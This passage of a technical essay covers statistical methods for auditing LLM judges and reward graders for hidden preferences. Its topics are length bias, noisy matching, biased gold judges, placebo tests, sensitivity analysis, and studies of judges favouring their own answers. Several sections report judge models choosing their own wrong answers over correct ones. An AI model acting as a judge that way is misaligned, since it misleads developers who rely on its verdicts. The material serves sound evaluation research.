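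Matching on this score removes 70% of the quality difference. The remaining 30% has the same sign as the original difference, so noise makes a grader appear to favour traits that accompany good responses and penalise traits that accompany bad ones. A tighter caliper doesn't help, because the measured scores in the example are already identical. Checking that the two members of each pair have the same average primary score doesn't help either. *Covariate balancing with measurement error* (2024) proves a similar result for methods that reweight the groups instead of pairing them. With these methods, the true characteristics stay unbalanced even in an infinitely large sample.

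Education researchers know this problem well. Eriksson and Häggström (2014), in *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact*, simulated 1,000 studies of children who took an arithmetic test twice and whose ability never changed. The children also had a characteristic that was related to their ability but had no effect on learning. When they controlled for the first test score, the characteristic still appeared to improve learning in more than 98% of the simulations. They then reanalysed a published study of 105 first graders and found that the same error could account for the whole reported effect.

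More data makes the mistake harder to notice. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In their simulation of 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, 92% of the runs showed a statistically significant false association. The false-positive rate rises with sample size because a larger sample estimates the same biased value more precisely. In the length audit, the confidence interval would narrow around 0.3 instead of zero with more data.

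Westfall and Yarkoni also found that false positives were most common when reliability was moderate. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* concludes from derivations that allow the predictor and the control variable to have different reliabilities that this pattern is an artefact. In an audit, a word count measures the trait almost perfectly and only the primary score is noisy, so the leftover quality difference falls as the primary score becomes more reliable.

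### How reliable the scores are

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable for an LLM judge. Matching on the scores of a judge that only just met this standard would leave 30% of a quality difference in place. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same pair of answers 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common one. The study is small, and its answers were deliberately close in quality, which makes reversals more likely.

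Rerunning a judge reveals only the errors that change from run to run. If the judge misreads a proof the same way every time, its scores will be consistent but wrong, so reliability estimated from reruns can be too high.

Reliability also depends on which responses the judge has scored. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72% of its verdicts wrong when checking short science answers against ten-point checklists. In simulations with this error rate, a common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. An auditor therefore can't assume that a coefficient measured on a varied benchmark holds for a set of answers to one task.

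For example, suppose a judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the quality of answers across a whole benchmark has a standard deviation of 2 points, reliability is 0.8. If quality has a standard deviation of only 1 point among the long answers to a single task, and the same among the short ones, reliability within each group is 0.5. The second figure belongs in the formula, because the auditor matches within tasks and the derivation uses the spread within each group. Matching would therefore leave half the quality difference, rather than the fifth implied by the benchmark-wide figure.

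Human ratings can also be noisy. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of three trained raters to test whether LLM judges favour their own answers. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement beyond chance, averaged 0.28. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but alpha can be low despite frequent agreement when most scores are similar. If 0.28 were the reliability of one rater, the Spearman–Brown formula would give a reliability of about 0.54 for the average of three. Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability among raters can inflate their estimates of bias.

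Averaging two LLM judges helps only if their errors differ. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* matches responses on the average score of two judges, whose rank correlation was 0.658. If the judges' errors were independent and each judge had a reliability of 0.658, their average would have a reliability of about 0.79. But shared errors also raise the correlation between judges, and averaging doesn't remove them.

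### Detecting and correcting the error

The most direct check is to score every response a second time, with different raters or a different kind of judge. The auditor matches on the first score and compares the second scores within the pairs. In the length example, the first scores would be equal but the second scores would differ by 0.3 points on average. If the second set of errors is independent of the first and of the trait, this average difference estimates the difference in true quality that remains after matching. Eriksson and Häggström describe a similar safeguard for education studies, in which children take two tests before the training begins. An analysis that finds a training effect between those two tests must be biased.

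If the auditor knows the reliability, there is also a formula for correcting a regression. Suppose the regression estimates a preference of $\hat\delta$ and finds that each point of primary score adds $\hat\gamma$ points to the grader's score. The corrected preference is

$$\hat\delta - \hat\gamma\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,\big(\bar S_1 - \bar S_0\big),$$

where $\bar S_1$ and $\bar S_0$ are the mean primary scores with and without the trait. The division by $\rho$ is necessary because noise also makes the grader seem less sensitive to quality than it is.

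If the estimated preference is 0.5 points, $\hat\gamma$ is 0.7 and the mean scores differ by one point, the corrected preference is 0.42 points at a reliability of 0.9, 0.20 at 0.7 and 0.03 at 0.6. An auditor who isn't sure of the reliability can report all three. *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect* (2016) describes earlier work on causal inference that used both approaches, correcting with a known reliability and analyzing a range of possible error variances.

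The correction assumes the primary score is equally accurate for both groups, which may not be true. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the assumptions used to correct a judge's errors may hold better for some models than others. They may also hold better for short answers than long ones, because a long answer gives a judge more to misread. The auditor should therefore estimate reliability separately for responses with and without the trait.

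When the grader and the primary score use the same scale, the auditor could avoid matching by subtracting the primary score from the grader's score for each response and comparing the average difference for long and short answers. In the example, this correctly gives zero, whereas matching gives 0.3. However, subtraction works only if the grader's score rises by exactly one point for each point of quality. If it rises by 1.5, the grader will appear to favor long answers by half a point.

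Statisticians call this kind of conflict between two reasonable analyses Lord's paradox. Eriksson and Häggström show that the test scores alone can't show which analysis is right, because different assumptions about how ability changes can produce equivalent data. *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies* reports that matching on earlier outcomes reduces bias in some settings and creates it in others. An auditor needs outside evidence, such as repeated ratings, to choose between the analyses.

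Controlling for a noisy measure is sufficient in the special case where that measure itself determined who received the treatment, as *Sensitivity analysis for bias due to a misclassfied confounding variable* (2019) points out. For example, a coding model might run the available tests and write "all tests pass" whenever they do. The tests measure correctness imperfectly, but the sentence depends on correctness only through their result. Among programs with the same test result, those with the sentence and those without it would then be equally good on average. If the model always followed this rule, there would be no passing programs without the sentence to match against, so the audit needs some responses in which the model left it out for unrelated reasons.

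### Coarse and incomplete scores

Even a primary score with no random error can be the same for responses that differ in quality. Suppose an auditor matches maths solutions on whether the final answer is correct. Among the correct solutions, 90% of the long ones contain valid reasoning, but only 60% of the short ones do, and the rest reach the right answer by luck. A grader that ignores length gives 8 points for valid reasoning and 5 for a lucky answer. The long solutions then average 7.7 points and the short ones 6.8, a gap of 0.9 points that comes entirely from the difference in reasoning.

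Reducing a continuous quality to pass or fail loses a lot of information. Matching on pass or fail removes about 64% of the quality difference between the two groups being compared if quality is normally distributed, half the responses pass, and the groups differ only slightly. Matching on a noisy score with a reliability of 0.64 would remove about as much. By the same calculation, matching on five equal-sized bands removes about 90%, in line with Cochran's result.

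The auditor can check for this problem by measuring quality more finely within each level of the primary score. For code, the auditor could run a second set of tests on programs that all passed the first set. For mathematics, experts could check the reasoning in 200 correct solutions without seeing the grader's scores. If the longer solutions are better, the auditor can use the finer measure as the primary score, at least for that smaller sample.

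Dimensions that the score omits, such as the clarity of a medical answer, cause the same error. In speech, for example, a longer recording may include words that are harder to pronounce or have a different rhythm, so *AudioJudge* tests for length bias only on chatbot conversations and leaves out tasks about how speech sounds.

The auditor can also match answers on clarity, but first has to decide whether the grader was supposed to reward it. If the developer wanted the grader to reward only accuracy, a preference for clarity is itself unwanted, but it is distinct from a preference for length. The auditor needs to separate the two, because penalising long answers would be a poor way to correct a grader that overvalues clarity.

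### A gold judge that shares the bias

A gold judge's errors may also depend on the trait. Suppose the gold judge adds one point to every long answer. If a long and a short answer then have the same gold score, the long one must be one point worse in substance. A grader with the same bias takes off a point for substance and adds one for length, so it gives both answers the same score. The audit finds no preference, although the grader overrates long answers by one point.

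Let $b$ be the gold judge's bonus for the trait and $g$ the grader's. If both judges otherwise give one point for each point of quality, the audit measures $g - b$. For example, if the trait is length and $b = 1$, a grader with a bonus of 0.4 points will seem to penalise length by 0.6 points, and a grader that ignores length will seem to penalise it by a full point.

Under the assumptions of the earlier derivation, this error and the one from noise simply add up:

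$$\text{matched gap} = (g - b) + (1-\rho)\,\big(\bar S_1 - \bar S_0\big).$$

Suppose both bonuses are one point, reliability is 0.7, and long answers really are one point better. The gold judge then rates them two points higher on average, so the matched gap is $0 + 0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$ points. Repeated scores from the same gold judge can help estimate the second term, but not $b$.

Different graders may well share biases. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested graders for 12 biases and found that strong graders of different kinds were still highly susceptible to several of them. Its examples were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model, and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller reward model that was right on 83% of the unmodified comparisons. The two may not favour a trait by the same amount, but an auditor can't assume that their mistakes are unrelated.

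A written checklist doesn't necessarily keep length from affecting the score. Zhu's judge gave credit for 10.4% of the points that answers failed to make, but denied credit for only 0.1% of the points they did make. Many answers contained sentences on the same topic as a missing point. If such sentences lead the judge to give undeserved credit, padding an answer with them will raise its score even though nothing on the checklist concerns length. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 errors, so fixing a few lines might remove many of the errors.

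The results of Spiliopoulou and colleagues are ambiguous for a similar reason. Their LLM judges rated longer answers higher, but the association effectively disappeared once they controlled for human scores. This adjustment cannot distinguish between length having no effect on the judges beyond its relation to quality and the judges and human raters overvaluing length to the same degree.

An auditor can test the gold judge for length bias by adding text with no useful content to a sample of answers and scoring both versions. If the padding raises gold scores by 0.4 points, the auditor can add about 0.4 points to the measured preference, provided natural length has the same effect as padding. The auditor can also repeat the audit with a different primary score. Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced their human scores with ratings from LLM judges that were not among the models being compared,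 and their estimates remained similar. This makes an error specific to the human raters less likely, but it isn't evidence against an error that people and language models share.

### Traits that travel together

Matching answers on a perfectly accurate primary score still doesn't show which of several related traits, such as length and lists, a grader favours. Suppose a model has written 200 equally good answers to one task, and the grader adds 0.6 points for a list and nothing for length. If the answers with lists also tend to be longer, longer answers will score higher on average, and the grader will appear to favour length.

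| | With a list | Grader's mean | Without a list | Grader's mean | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 75 | 8.6 | 25 | 8.0 | 8.45 |
| Short answers | 25 | 8.6 | 75 | 8.0 | 8.15 |

Matching on quality alone gives a 0.3-point preference for length. Matching on both quality and whether the answer has a list reduces that preference to zero. The auditor can then match on quality and length, compare answers with and without lists, and find the 0.6-point preference for lists. Each extra trait to match on leaves fewer pairs, as does each extra measure of quality.

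The usual tests for length bias don't always separate length from informativeness. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that can look at images, measures length bias as the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. A judge that ignored length but favoured more informative answers would also get a positive result, because informative answers are usually longer.

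In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of comparisons, and the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge can therefore appear competent on one set of responses because the trait it favours usually accompanies the right answer in that set.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from completeness with two kinds of rewritten pairs. The first compares an answer with an expanded version that is no better. The second compares a complete answer with a truncated one, so the longer version is better. A grader that judges only by length will choose the longer version in both kinds of pair, while one that judges only by quality will choose it only in the second.

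Three of the five judges favoured the expanded answers, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. They also chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases, so they seem to favour both length and completeness. A Claude model slightly disfavoured the expanded answers, with a score of −0.12, but chose the complete answer 96% of the time. An auditor who used only the pairs of complete and truncated answers could easily have mistaken all four judges' choices for a preference for length.

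Matching on every related trait is sometimes a mistake. Caveats take words, so an answer with several caveats will usually be longer than one without them. If an auditor studying caveats requires both answers to have the same length, the answer without caveats must use those words for something else, perhaps another example. The comparison then measures caveats against examples. That helps a developer decide how best to use 300 words, but it doesn't show what happens when a model adds a caveat to an existing answer.

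Lamparth and colleagues make this point more generally. They call a feature spurious if true quality doesn't depend on it once all the other chosen features are fixed. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which others are chosen. Length, for example, can reflect features such as detail and explanation, and if these are left out, length itself will look relevant to quality. They also found that longer language model responses tend to be more sycophantic, so an audit of either length or sycophancy should at least measure the other.

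### Traits that change the primary score

The trait may also cause higher quality. A model that writes out its working may solve more problems because the extra steps help it avoid mistakes. In the earlier example of 200 maths answers, the raw gap between long and short answers was 1.7 points, of which 1.2 came from correctness. If length caused the difference in correctness, the total effect of length on the grader's score would be 1.7 points. Matching on correctness removes the 1.2 points and leaves 0.5.

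An auditor looking for a hidden preference needs the 0.5-point difference. A grader that rewards correct answers should give credit for working that leads to them, so only the 0.5 points are unearned. If a developer subtracted all 1.7 points from long answers, training would discourage the working that made them correct.

The same figure captures only part of length's effect on the score. During training, all 1.7 points can help longer answers become more common. The figure is also misleading if the trait raises the rating used for matching without improving the response, as flattery can with human raters. Matching then hides part of the grader's preference, as it does with a biased gold judge.

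To find out whether a trait such as length affects correctness, the auditor can randomly tell the model to answer each task briefly or at length. If the model solves more problems when told to write at length, then length or something else in the instruction has raised its accuracy. If it does not, long answers may be better because the model writes more when it already knows the solution. In that case quality affects length, and matching removes exactly the confounding it should.

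Matching on a score that the trait affects can also create a new difference between the groups. Suppose a model can solve a problem either by spotting a neat approach or by working carefully, and half of the long attempts and half of the short ones use the neat approach. Long attempts succeed 90% of the time with the neat approach and 50% without it. Short attempts succeed 70% of the time with it and 10% without it. So 70% of the long attempts and 40% of the short ones are correct, as in the earlier example.

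Before matching, long and short attempts are equally likely to use the neat approach. Among correct attempts, however, 64% of the long ones and 88% of the short ones use it, because a short attempt rarely succeeds any other way. If the grader adds a point for the neat approach and ignores length, it will score the correct short attempts 0.23 points higher on average, and the audit will report a length penalty that doesn't exist.

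Epidemiologists call this collider bias, which occurs when researchers hold fixed something that both the trait and another factor affect. The auditor can avoid the bias by also matching on the neat approach, if it can be recognised. The auditor can also use rewritten pairs, since the long and short versions of one solution normally use the same approach.

### Placebo tests

A placebo test looks for an effect that shouldn't exist if the method is working, as *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* explains. Epidemiologists run such tests with negative controls. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) write in *Negative controls and how to use them* that a control can detect confounding only if it has no causal connection with the treatment or outcome it is meant to test and is subject to the same sources of bias as the original comparison.

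An auditor can check whether matched outputs are equally good by replacing the grader with a measure the trait can't affect. Suppose the trait is explanatory comments in code, and the auditor has matched programs by how many visible tests they pass. Comments don't affect how a program runs, so they can't change its results on a hidden set of tests. If the commented programs pass more of the hidden tests, the matched programs were not equally good.

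The auditor can also keep the grader and replace the trait with a placebo, a trait the grader can't see or has no good reason to care about. If the grader sees only the final answer, the placebo could be the amount of private reasoning the model did before answering. Longer reasoning may go with better or worse answers, so this comparison is open to the same confounding as one based on visible length. But the placebo fails if longer reasoning also changes the style of the answer. The opening vowels in RATE's film reviews were also a placebo trait, because no sensible grader would care about them but they accompanied typos.

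A placebo can also be another person or model in the same situation as the one under suspicion. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how readily a judge accepts its own wrong answers and those of a similarly capable model, so that uncertainty on hard problems isn't mistaken for favouritism.

With many placebos, the auditor can estimate how large a false preference the method typically produces. Bots and colleagues describe this approach. Its original publication used 37 placebos for one medical question and 67 for another. Suppose 50 placebo traits show an average preference of 0.10 points, with a standard deviation of 0.15 after allowing for sampling error, and the suspected trait shows a preference of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.05. That is six standard errors from zero, which the usual test would treat as very strong evidence. But it is only about 1.3 standard deviations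 above the placebo average, which isn't unusual.

This calculation assumes that the method's errors are normally distributed and are similar for the suspected trait and the placebos. Fifty placebos unrelated to quality would all give preferences near zero and make the audit look more reliable than it is. Better placebos would be about as strongly related to the primary score as the suspected trait is.

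An unsound audit can still pass a placebo test. *Negative controls* points out that opposing biases can cancel out, and that a control can fail for reasons other than confounding. In the audit of comments, noise might make commented code look better while a flaw in the hidden tests makes it look worse. The auditor would then see no difference in the hidden-test results, even though the matched programs differed in quality.

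### How strong a hidden factor would have to be

No check can rule out every difference between matched responses, but a sensitivity analysis can estimate how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to overturn the result. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed the best-known method for matched pairs. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) presents it as a limit on how much the odds of treatment can differ within a pair.

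In an audit, the treatment is the trait. If matching has worked perfectly, either response in a pair was equally likely to be the one with the trait. Rosenbaum's method supposes that an unmeasured factor, such as clarity, made the odds of having the trait up to $\Gamma$ times as high for one response as for the other. The probability $\pi$ that a particular response in the pair is the one with the trait must then satisfy

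$$\frac{1}{1+\Gamma} \le \pi \le \frac{\Gamma}{1+\Gamma}.$$

The probability is one half when $\Gamma = 1$ and can be anywhere from one third to two thirds when $\Gamma = 2$. For each value of $\Gamma$, the auditor calculates the largest $p$-value that the unmeasured factor could produce if the grader had no preference. *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds to Address Concerns About Interactions* (2020) calls this the worst-case $p$-value.

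Suppose an audit has one pair from each of 200 tasks, and the grader scores the response with the trait higher in 124 of them. With $\Gamma = 1$, the probability of at least 124 by chance is about 0.0004. With $\Gamma = 1.25$, an unmeasured factor could give the response with the trait a chance of up to $1.25/2.25 = 0.56$ of scoring higher in every pair, and the worst-case $p$-value is about 0.04. With $\Gamma = 1.3$, it is about 0.07. The result is therefore no longer significant at the 5% level if clarity, or anything else the auditor didn't measure, can shift the odds of the trait by about 30%.

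This is reassuring only if the unmeasured differences are likely to be small. For comparison, suppose that in the first example, with its noisy ratings, quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points within each group, the group means differ by one point, and reliability is 0.7. The difference in true quality between two responses with the same rating then has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. A quality difference of that size multiplies the odds of the trait by about 1.7, well above 1.3, so ordinary rating noise could be enough to explain the 124 pairs.

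The worst case is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that the unmeasured factor also determines which response the grader scores higher. Clarity might be only one of many things that affect the score, in which case a given $\Gamma$ would weaken the conclusion less. But *An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study* (2012) notes that even if a study had no unmeasured bias, its data could not prove that. The data could at most show that small or moderate biases would not change the conclusion.

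When an audit finds no preference, the auditor should ask how large a bias in the gold judge would hide a preference that matters. If a half-point preference in the grader would be a problem, a half-point bonus from the gold judge is enough to hide it. The padding test can show whether the gold judge gives such a bonus.

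## Testing whether judges favour their own answers

Developers often use the same language model to write answers and to judge them, and the judge may prefer its own answers to equally good ones from other models. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) call this self-preference in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. It is a hidden preference in which the trait is that the judge wrote the answer.

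A judge that usually chooses its own answers may be right. If a model's answers are better than a rival's in 80% of comparisons, the model should choose its own answers 80% of the time when it acts as the judge. The auditor therefore has to hold quality fixed, as with any other trait. The auditor can do this by comparing how different judges treat the same answer, since it is one judge's own and not the others'. Rewriting the answer helps little, because it doesn't change who wrote it.

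### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare the judge's verdicts with those of gold judges that wrote neither answer. Let $\delta$ be the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, and $b$ the judge's bonus for its own work. The DBG score is

$$\mathrm{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta_x + b) - \sigma(\delta_x)\big],$$

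where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the average is over prompts. In practice, the score is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold judges' win rate for the same answers. Three models served as gold judges: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They agreed with human annotators on 74% of a sample of comparisons.

Subtracting the gold judges' rate from a model's own rate can reverse the conclusion about which model favours itself. On AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, and Llama chose its own 50% of the time. The gold judges chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time and Llama's 45.5%, so Qwen's score is −2.2 points and Llama's is +4.5. The scores suggest that Llama favours itself and Qwen does not, whereas the raw rates suggest that Qwen favours itself slightly and Llama is neutral.

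The score depends on the opponent as well as the bonus. A bonus of 0.5 raises the win rate by 12 points when the two answers are equally good, but by less than 2 points when $\delta = 3$, because the judge would nearly always have chosen its own answer anyway.

A more serious problem is that the formula assumes the judge can tell good answers from bad ones as well as the gold judges can. Suppose a judge gives its own answers no bonus but is only half as sensitive to quality, so it chooses its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta/2)$. If the gold judges choose its answers 20% of the time, it will choose them 33% of the time and get a DBG score of +13 points. A strong model with the same weakness, whose answers the gold judges choose 80% of the time, would get −13.

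Some of the largest DBG scores are close to what random choice would produce. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without post-training, chose its own answers over those of Llama-3.1-70B 49.5% of the time, while the gold judges chose the 8B model's answers 27.9% of the time. The difference gives a DBG score of 21.6 points, but a coin toss would have scored 22.1.

The same doubt applies to a proposed remedy. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in one style, and used the other two gold judges to score the results. When the style was "attractive", the small Llama model's DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, but the win rate it gave its own answers barely moved, from 49.5% to 49.8%. The score fell because the win rate the gold judges gave those answers rose from 30.8% to 42.6%. Rewriting had made the two models' answers more equal, and there is no sign that it made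 the judge fairer.

### Tasks with checkable answers

An auditor can avoid relying on gold judges by using questions with known answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven other models. The tasks were mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programming problems with tests (MBPP+). Each judge saw every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie.

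The analysis focuses on questions that exactly one of the two models got right. When the judge chooses its own answer to one of these questions, the self-preference is legitimate if that answer is correct. Otherwise, the judge has chosen a wrong answer over a correct one, which the paper calls harmful self-preference.

Better models chose their own answers more often, mostly for good reason. On MATH500, the correlation between a model's accuracy and how often it preferred its own answers was 0.80. On questions that only one of the two models got right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 96.6% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU.

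These figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge answers 95 of 100 such questions correctly, and votes for its own answer on 90 of those 95 and on four of the five it got wrong. Then 96% of its votes for itself are legitimate, although it votes for 80% of its own wrong answers. A strong model makes few mistakes, so the harmful rate is estimated from few cases. In a later reproduction, Qwen2.5-72B had only 20 wrong answers to judge on MATH500.

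Rubric graders can also be tested this way if their criteria are checkable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses rubric items that a response either meets or fails. It varies whether the judge marks one item at a time, marks all of them together, or reports only the fraction met.

When the correct answer is known, the auditor can tell that the judge made a mistake by preferring a wrong answer, but not that it did so because it wrote that answer itself. If the judge works through the problem again and reaches the same wrong number, it will prefer any answer with that number, whoever wrote it.

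### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang and colleagues matched answers by quality for requests without an answer key. Two models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini-2.5-Pro, rated the answers on a ten-point scale, and answers counted as matched if their ratings differed by no more than a set amount (the caliper). Twenty other models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts and then judged pairs that included their own answers. The ratings cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotation.

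To check the matches, three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of similar quality. On cases chosen to be close, their groups agreed with the automated classification of pairs as equal or unequal 79.8% of the time.

For each judge, Yang and colleagues calculate the share of equal-quality pairs in which it chose its own answer in both orders. They subtract a baseline from pairs of other models' answers with similar ratings, where one answer is designated the target and the baseline is how often the judge chose the target in both orders:

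$$\beta = P(\text{chooses its own answer twice}) - P(\text{chooses the target twice}).$$

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from Meituan, favoured itself the most. It chose its own answer twice in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, so $\beta$ was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was at the other extreme, with 19.3% against 42.2% and a $\beta$ of −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

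A neutral score could also come from a judge that can't tell good answers from bad. The researchers therefore gave each model 100 pairs whose ratings differed by at least 2.5 points and required it to choose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Thirteen models passed. Six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three were in between. Passing the test therefore did not ensure that a model was neutral between answers of similar quality.

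Subtracting the baseline does not remove general preferences for style or length, although the paper claims it does. The baseline covers ordered pairs of other models' answers, so each answer in a pair is equally likely to be the target. On average, it therefore equals half the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer in both orders. This corrects for judges swayed by position, but a preference for style cancels out of the baseline and remains in the first term.

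Suppose a judge always chooses the longer answer and its own answers are always the longest. It will choose its own answer in every pair, against a baseline of 50%, so $\beta$ will be 0.5 even though authorship has no effect. An auditor could test for this by showing LongCat's pairs to other judges. If they also choose LongCat's answers about 74% of the time, the cause is something in the answers that the ratings didn't capture. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that its answers lack a feature it rewards in every model's answers.

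The same paper tests a way to reduce the bias. The judge picks the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of these five choices becomes its verdict. For four models with high bias, this reduced $\beta$ by 31.5% on average. LongCat's $\beta$ fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was below 20%.

### Replacing the judge's wrong answer

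A judge that ignores authorship can still appear to favour itself, because the questions it answers wrongly tend to be the ones it is least able to judge. Suppose a judge and a rival have answered 100 questions, and exactly one of them is right each time. The judge is right on 80 easy questions and recognises this every time. On the other 20 it is wrong and cannot tell which answer is correct, so it picks at random. On average, it then votes for itself on 90 questions when it was right on only 80, because it chooses half of its own wrong answers.

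In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues write this excess as

$$\text{bias} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-\ell),$$

where $a$ is the share of comparisons the judge deserves to win, $h$ is its average vote for its own answer when it deserves to lose, and $\ell$ is its average vote for its own answer when it deserves to win. A vote here is the probability the judge gives to choosing an answer. In the example, the bias is $0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0 = 0.1$, or ten extra votes in 100.

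Their control, the evaluator-quality baseline, replaces the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from another model to the same question. The opponent stays the same. If $s(y, r)$ is the judge's vote for answer $y$ over opponent $r$, the test statistic is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(y_{\text{own}}, r) - s(y_{\text{other}}, r)\big].$$

In the coin-tossing example, both votes are 50%, so the difference is zero. A positive difference means the judge favours its own losing answers over other models' losing answers. This comparison uses exact matching on the task and on a two-valued primary score, in the cases where self-preference does harm.

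Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, including both by Chen and colleagues. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant. On average, the control reproduced 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4% that might be due to authorship. The body of the paper attributes the 89.6% to the judges' uncertainty, but the abstract describes the significant results as "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which could suggest that they contain most of the effect.

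This average combines very different results. Some reductions exceed 100%, because the judge voted for other models' losing answers more often than for its own. For Qwen2.5-72B on MMLU, the reduction was 69%. Its average vote for its own wrong answers was 62.0%, compared with 42.7% for other models' wrong answers, leaving a gap of 19.3 points.

The control also changes which judges look biased. Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and gold judgments that Chen, Wang and colleagues had released for AlpacaEval. For two Qwen2.5 models judged against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the results were:

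| Judge | DBG score | Vote for its own losing answers | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 41.7 points | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 14 billion parameters | 2.1 points | 24.9% | 9.2 points |

The smaller model gave losing answers about half its vote no matter who wrote them, as a coin toss would, although the DBG score suggests that it is far more biased than the larger model. The larger model was a much better judge overall, but its remaining errors favoured its own answers. On MMLU, this excess preference for a model's own answers rose steadily with size across the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion.

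Random guessing cannot explain every high rate of harmful self-preference. If contradictory verdicts count as ties, a judge that guessed independently in each order would choose its own wrong answer only 25% of the time, far below the 86% for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500. The judge could instead be repeating the mistake it made when answering. To test this, Roytburg and colleagues restricted the control to other models' answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. The results were consistent with the main ones but less precise, so repeated mistakes probably don't account for all of the remaining preference.

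They also measured the votes' uncertainty using entropy, which is highest when the judge is evenly split and zero when it is certain. On questions where the judge's own answer lost, entropy was similar whether the judge was evaluating itself or another model (correlation 0.85). They take this as further evidence that much of the effect comes from uncertainty rather than authorship. But a 90% vote for an answer and a 10% vote for it have the same entropy, so similar entropy doesn't show that the judge treated the two answers alike.

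The control's main weakness is that two answers can both lose to the same opponent without being equally bad. For news summaries, the replacements for GPT-4's losing answers came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3, and GPT-4 favoured its own summaries 18 to 23 points less than the replacements. GPT-4 may be biased against its own summaries, or the replacements may just have been better. Across datasets, though, the judges' win rates were close to those of the models that supplied the replacements, so the models usually didn't differ much in ability.

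Chen, Wei and colleagues found that having the judge reason in writing before its verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Under the new control, this method gave inconsistent results, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more after reasoning. Yang and colleagues also found that reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly.

### Familiarity or self-recognition

The preference that survives these controls might depend on how familiar the text is and not on who wrote it. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the text before it, and perplexity summarises how unexpected a whole answer is:

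$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\Big).$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$th of the answer's $n$ tokens, $y_{<i}$ is the tokens before it, and $x$ is the prompt. The perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth.

A model's answers usually have low perplexity for that model because it wrote them by choosing tokens to which it assigned high probability. Yang and both groups of Chen and colleagues strengthened this tendency by having models always pick the most likely next token. A judge that rewards predictable text would favour its own answers without recognising them, and would also favour another model's answer that was equally predictable.

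The rival explanation is self-recognition, in which the judge detects that it wrote the answer and favours it for that reason. Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 had some ability to recognise their own output, and that self-recognition and self-preference were correlated. But a judge might recognise its own writing because the text is predictable to it, and that predictability could also produce the preference.

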